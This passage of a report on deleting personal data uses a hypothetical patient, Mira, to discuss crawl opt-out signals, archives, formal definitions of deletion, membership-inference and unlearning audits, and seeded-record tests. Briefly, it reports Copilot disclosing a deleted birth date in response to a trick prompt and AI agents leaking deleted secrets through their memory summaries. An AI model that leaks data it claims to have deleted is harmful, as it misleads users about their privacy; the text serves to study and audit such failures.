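The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on more precise signals. Its 2025 drafts would let a website allow some uses, such as search, while refusing AI training. The website could state these preferences in robots.txt or in a header, a line of information that the server sends with each page. Common Crawl's archive format stores headers with the page, so a copy can keep the preference that applied on the day of the crawl, but later changes won't reach it. If the charity allowed training in May, the May copy will still carry that permission after Mira withdraws her consent in December.

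An old copy can reflect a new preference only if its holder checks the website again. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model released in September 2025, did something similar when they retroactively filtered their web data to respect copyright opt-outs, according to Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*.

Even this would miss Mira's page if the charity had deleted it without changing robots.txt. A developer could instead request every address again and drop the pages that no longer exist. This would remove Mira's page, but also a great deal of harmless text, because pages disappear for many ordinary reasons. It makes more sense to drop only pages for which the server returns the code for permanent deletion, so the charity should make sure its server returns that code.

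These signals are also controlled by whoever runs the website, so Mira cannot edit the charity's robots.txt file. A publisher that refuses AI training is usually protecting its business, not the people in its stories. A website's permission for training does not amount to consent from the people it describes.

### What archives, researchers and journalists would lose

Skrenta argues that the public should have a shared historical record of the web. Archives let journalists show that a company or government has quietly changed a page, and they would be much less useful if anyone could remove an embarrassing one. Researchers also need old datasets to learn what went into systems that people still use. Human Rights Watch could find the children's photos only because LAION-5B was open, and notes that outsiders can't examine the big AI companies' private datasets.

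Attempts to keep material away from AI developers already affect archives. More than 340 local news websites in the United States limit the Internet Archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab analysis that Techdirt covered in June 2026. Nieman Lab had earlier reported that large publishers blocked the archive because they feared AI companies would take training data from it. In another Techdirt article that June, Tori Noble argues that some companies are trying to build their business models into the IETF's standards at the expense of journalists and researchers who depend on crawling. Her concern is reasonable because a signal that blocks crawlers indiscriminately makes the archive less complete without deleting anyone's data from existing copies.

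These arguments apply much less to one patient who asks an archive to remove one page. The GDPR's exception for archiving and research applies only if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. An archive with hundreds of billions of pages can lose Mira's page without noticeable harm. The answer would be different if the charity wanted to remove a page that exaggerated a treatment's success. Even then, the archive could remove Mira's photo, name and other identifying details, and keep the charity's claims.

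An archive can also close a page to the public and keep a copy for approved researchers. This is useful when the page has some historical importance and the archive cannot yet decide what to do with it. But the copy is still personal data, and someone could steal it or restore it by mistake, so an archive would need a good reason to keep Mira's story this way.

Most of the useful record of a withdrawn dataset can be kept without the personal data. Duke could have deleted the footage and kept a page with the dataset's description, its licence, the reason for the withdrawal and a request to stop using copies. Historians would still know what the dataset was, and a researcher who came across DukeMTMC-ReID in 2020 could have learned why not to use it.

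## Checking that the deletion reached every copy

Suppose the contractor has emailed the clinic to say that Mira's file is gone, the charity's page no longer loads, and the model's developer reports that it has retrained the model without her page. The journalist hasn't answered. Somebody at the clinic now has to decide what to tell Mira, relying mostly on what others have reported.

*ExD* (Ramokapane and Rashid, 2023) reviewed research on how people delete data from digital services and found that users see little of how a service handles their request and get no clear assurance that the data are gone.

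### How much each piece of evidence is worth

The table runs from the evidence that is easiest to fake to the evidence that is hardest to fake.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A recipient's statement | Someone read the request and answers for the reply | That anyone deleted anything |
| A deletion receipt or log | Which command ran, on which system and when | Copies in systems the command did not cover |
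| A search by an outside auditor | Surviving copies in the places searched | That no copies exist elsewhere |
| Seeded test records | How often the deletion process fails | Whether Mira's own copies are gone |
| A cryptographic proof | One exact fact, such as the absence of an entry from a published list | Anything outside the system it describes |

Stronger evidence of deletion tends to cover less of the data. The charity's statement can cover everything it holds, including a printout in a drawer, while a cryptographic proof may cover only a single file. The clinic therefore shouldn't rely on the strongest evidence alone.

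A useful receipt lists the item numbers, the systems, the deletion method, the time and the number of records that matched. The number of matches matters because a deletion command that matches nothing still finishes without an error. A digital signature shows who issued the receipt and that nobody has altered it since, but the issuer can still sign a false receipt.

Logs are better evidence that a deletion failed than that it succeeded. Robol and colleagues designed a monitoring system that compares a log of consents with a log of database queries. If the logs show that a newsletter program read Mira's photo two days after she withdrew consent, the clinic has proof that something went wrong. A log with no such queries is much weaker evidence that every copy is gone, because someone can use a copy on a laptop without querying the database.

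A data holder cannot, in general, prove that it has deleted something. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) point out in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* that a dishonest holder can always make a secret copy first. Proof is possible only under special conditions, such as when the data is stored in quantum states or on a device with a known, limited memory. An auditor can fill the limited-memory device with random data and ask for all of it back. If the device returns everything, it had no room left for the old contents. This could work for a small sensor but not for a company that rents cloud storage.

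### A formal definition of deletion

Garg and colleagues therefore assume that the holder wants to delete everything, and ask how it can tell whether its system does so. They compare two histories. In the real one, Mira gives the clinic her data and later has all of it deleted, while the clinic deals with everyone else as usual. In the ideal one, she never contacts the clinic. The clinic has deleted her data properly if nobody could distinguish the two histories by examining the clinic's memory and everything that everyone else has seen.

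In symbols, let *s* be the final state of the clinic's memory and *v* the view of everyone else, meaning all the messages they sent and received. Let *D* be any test that examines both and outputs 1 if it guesses that the history was real. The clinic complies if, for every such test and however Mira and the others behave within the rules of the model,

|P(*D*(*s*_real, *v*_real) = 1) − P(*D*(*s*_ideal, *v*_ideal) = 1)| ≤ ε(λ).

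Here λ is a security setting, such as key length, and ε(λ) has to shrink towards zero very fast as λ grows. If ε is exactly zero, deletion is perfect.

This standard is hard to meet. If the clinic stores files one after another and deletes Mira's, the gap reveals the size of the missing file, so the clinic fails. It also fails if it keeps her old consent form, a suppression list, or a list of deletions to replay after a restore, since none of these would exist if she had never come. Garg and colleagues suggest a looser version that lets the holder keep a record that it deleted something, but not of what it deleted. A list of random record numbers might pass that version, but a hash of Mira's email address would not.

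The strict definition also rules out passing data on, because the recipient's view would then differ between the two histories. Garg and colleagues therefore offer a conditional definition, which uses the final state of everyone else's memory instead of their view. Under this definition, the contractor may receive Mira's photo, provided its memory ends up as if it hadn't. The guarantee applies only if the other parties delete properly when asked. If the clinic meets the conditional definition and her photo still turns up at the contractor, the contractor is at fault. The journalist may lawfully keep the story, so the condition fails and Mira has no guarantee in that case.

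### Why later researchers changed the definition

The strict definition's main weakness is that no public website can satisfy it. Once a visitor reads Mira's page, what that visitor has seen differs from what they would have seen if she had never taken part. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, object that this excludes bulletin boards and public directories, whose purpose is to show people's data to others.

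Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, had already separated deletion from secrecy. In their version, anything the holder's memory still reveals about the deleted person must be deducible from what others have already seen. Cohen and colleagues consider this too permissive. A bulletin board that records who has read each post could keep every post that anyone had read, and the charity could keep Mira's page for the same reason.

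Their alternative, deletion-as-control, lets the holder use the data freely until the person asks for deletion. After the deletion, other people's messages alone must be enough to explain what is in the holder's memory. The test is to replay everyone's messages except Mira's to the holder's software, which must be able to reach the same final state using random choices that look as random as the original ones. If a stranger copied her story and posted it on the same board, the stranger's post can stay.

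Deletion-as-control suits the charity's website better than the original definition does, but a holder can satisfy it while reposts of Mira's story remain online. It also lets a developer ignore her request if it trained its model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, and then deleted the dataset. Courts have not settled whether that would satisfy the GDPR.

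### Testing a model for one page

An auditor can't find Mira's page by inspecting a model's weights, so they have to test the model's behaviour. Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. The simplest test measures how well the model predicts the text. An unusually good prediction may mean that the model was trained on the text, or only that the text is easy to predict.

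Researchers usually score these tests by AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 methods on language models whose training data are public, so they knew the right answers. The best two methods averaged only 0.68, and one of them just compares how well the model predicts the text with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it.

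The two groups of texts had been matched for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. Deliberately mismatching them changed some scores by as much as 0.42. A test can therefore appear to work well because it detects old articles, and an auditor can learn nothing about one patient's page from that result.

False positives are a serious problem in a dispute, and Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag texts that merely resemble a training text. They describe an auditor who tells a judge that a company used someone's data, and the company responds by showing how often the same test is wrong about similar items. If the charity's site had 40 patient stories in the same format, a test might flag Mira's even if the model had trained on the other 39 but not hers. The strongest tests reduce such errors by training comparison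 models, but *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes that an auditor facing a single deployed model cannot do this.

### When a good score is wrong

A score near 0.5 is a common sign that unlearning has worked. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tested this by retraining small models without 200 chosen records, so they knew the deletion from that training was complete. On a collection of books, the correctly retrained models scored 0.122 and 0.257, so an auditor would have rejected both. The comparison books came from a different population than the deleted ones. When the researchers compared one model's deleted texts with unused texts from the same source, its score rose from 0.257 to 0.523.

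The opposite error also occurred when one approximate unlearning method brought the average score close to 0.5 in four of seven settings, but only by wrecking the model. Its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose at least twelvefold on the records it was supposed to keep. An auditor should therefore also check that the model still works and that its predictions changed mainly for the deleted records. Ordinary further training moved the models up to 13% of the way towards the retrained result without deleting anything, so some movement in that direction is weak evidence of deletion.

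A test's flags are also less reliable when deletions are rare. Suppose a test catches 90% of deleted records and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among one deleted record and 100 others, it produces on average 0.9 correct flags and one false one, so most of its flags are wrong. Gulati and Wunder's best detectors, which compared the models before and after retraining, had AUCs above 0.99. Even so, Gulati and Wunder calculate that at the same 1-to-100 ratio, only 36.5% to 79.3% of the flagged records would be deleted ones.

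*Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes that developers produce such evidence themselves, by showing that the model's predictions changed for the deleted data and not for the rest. If the change is too small, the model is trained further to enlarge it. The size of the change is therefore poor evidence, because the developer has optimised the same figure it reports. The system also drafts its answers with the original model and rejects those that reveal deleted content. This is closer to filtering than to erasure, because the original model, with Mira's data in it, stays in use.

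### Marker facts and probing questions

Planting an invented marker before training avoids many of these difficulties. The charity could generate 1,000 codes for an invented patient, pick one at random and publish it on a web page. An auditor later measures how well the model predicts each code. If the model never trained on that page, the published code has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so the auditor knows the false-positive rate exactly. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) accepts this as sound evidence, along with watermarked training text and the extraction of substantial passages. A middling rank doesn't show that the page was absent from the training data, because a model may retain nothing measurable from a page it did train on.

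For an agent, the equivalent test is to tell it an invented secret, delete the secret and then ask for it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each such agent with a twin that never received the secret. If only the first agent gives the right answer, it can't be a lucky guess. When agents kept summaries, one direct question recovered 68% of the secrets in one set and 64% in another, and none from their twins.

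The same experiments show how an audit can miss a leak. Two models repeated the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases, but the scoring software recorded zero because the answers were in the wrong format. In another test, the memory no longer held one of a secret's three parts. No model could give the whole secret, but each still revealed the remaining parts in at least 69 of 104 cases. A test that counts a leak only when an agent gives Mira's full name and diagnosis would pass an agent that gives her town and her illness.

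The answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In the audit by Jarin and colleagues, Copilot denied having a user's birth date, then disclosed it in response to a trick prompt. The researchers had not yet deleted the saved memories at that point.

An agent may retain a trace of deleted data even if it answers every question correctly. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed the stored entries for an exchange from an assistant's memory. The assistant disclosed fewer deleted answers than when it was only told to forget, but a separate test could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never held the exchange.

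The clinic should use invented facts for all of these checks, because asking a commercial chatbot whether Mira has a particular illness sends her name and the illness to another company.

### An audit with 300 seeded records

Seeded records apply the same idea to the whole deletion process. Suppose the clinic adds records for 300 invented patients to its database, lets the usual exports and back-ups copy them, then deletes them with the procedure it used for Mira. An auditor then searches every known system and finds none of the records.

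That doesn't prove that nothing survives. If a share *p* of deleted records survives and the search finds a share *q* of the survivors, the probability of finding none of *n* records is

(1 − *pq*)^*n*.

The auditor looks for the largest surviving share, *p*, that would still produce an empty result 5% of the time. For a sample of *n* = 300 copies and a search that never misses a surviving copy, that share is about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the search finds nothing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of copies survive.

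| Share of survivors the search finds | Most that could survive, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 9.9% |

To estimate *q*, the auditor can leave another 50 seeds undeleted and see how many the search finds. If it finds 25, the best estimate of *q* is 50%. With so few seeds, though, *q* could be as low as 36%, which would raise the limit to almost 3%. If the auditor finds one of the 300 deleted records, the limit rises to about 1.6% assuming a perfect search, but finding out which system kept that record is more useful than the percentage.

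The formula also assumes that records survive independently of each other, which is often untrue because a forgotten server, for example, keeps every record it received. The auditor should therefore report results for each route separately. With 50 seeds on each of six routes, if none are found, the survival rate on any one route could still be as high as about 6%.

Seeds miss copies that nobody recorded because the test depends on what the clinic knows. They follow routes that exist now, so they never reach the laptop to which someone exported the patient stories last year, and the auditor searches only the systems on the list. An employee may also have sent Mira's story to a friend at a newspaper because it was a good story, which nobody would do with an invented patient's record.

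Contact details can reveal one of these copies only if its holder uses them to send a message. If the clinic gives each recipient a seed with a different email address, a message to the contractor's address after the deletion shows that the contractor, or someone it gave the data to, still has a copy.

### How a refusal reveals a deletion

If a chatbot refuses to discuss Mira but nobody else, that suggests somebody had her data removed. ChatGPT had the same problem with the names it would not write. Nonsense or a sudden change of subject can be as revealing as a refusal, so Tiwary and colleagues score how abnormal a model's answers look after unlearning.

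The remedy is to give outsiders the same answer about deleted people as about people who were never in the system. *Stored Is Not Supported* applies a similar rule to agents, whose status replies must not leak protected details. Clinic staff need the rule too, because telling a caller "we deleted her record" confirms that Mira was a patient. Mira herself should get a full account of the deletion.

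Comparing a model before and after deletion carries the same risk. An employee with both versions and a list of candidates could use Gulati and Wunder's detectors to work out who probably asked for deletion. The developer should therefore restrict access to the old version and delete it after the audit.

### What to report

A clinic that handles many withdrawals should publish a few figures, each with its denominator.

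| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients confirming | Confirmations divided by known recipients | Leaves out recipients nobody recorded |
| Time until the last confirmation | Days from the withdrawal to the final reply | Looks short if the clinic drops those who never reply |
| Rate of reappearance | Share of deleted items that somebody finds again within 90 days | Looks low if nobody searches |
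| Seeded survival | The upper limit from the audit, for each route | Covers only the routes the seeds took |
| Coverage of the records | Share of independently found copies that the records already listed | Unreliable if the searcher started from the records |

If an outside search finds 20 copies and the clinic's records list 15 of them, the records probably cover about three-quarters of the copies that such a search can find. This share is the only figure in the table that gives much information about unknown copies, and few organisations are likely to report it voluntarily.

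The clinic should also say what it counts as deleted. Sun and colleagues distinguish how soon deletion happens (latency) from how far it goes (depth), which ranges from hiding data in one service to removing them from the hardware. Google Cloud, for instance, promises to erase all copies within 180 days. Two equally fast clinics could report "two days" and "37 days" if the first counts a record as deleted once it is hidden and the second waits until its last back-up expires.

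In Mira's case, suppose the contractor confirmed deletion on day 4 and the charity on day 9. The third known recipient has not confirmed, so the time until the last confirmation is not yet known. The clinic should look for her story again after the contractor's next import and after any restore from a back-up, when deleted data are most likely to return.
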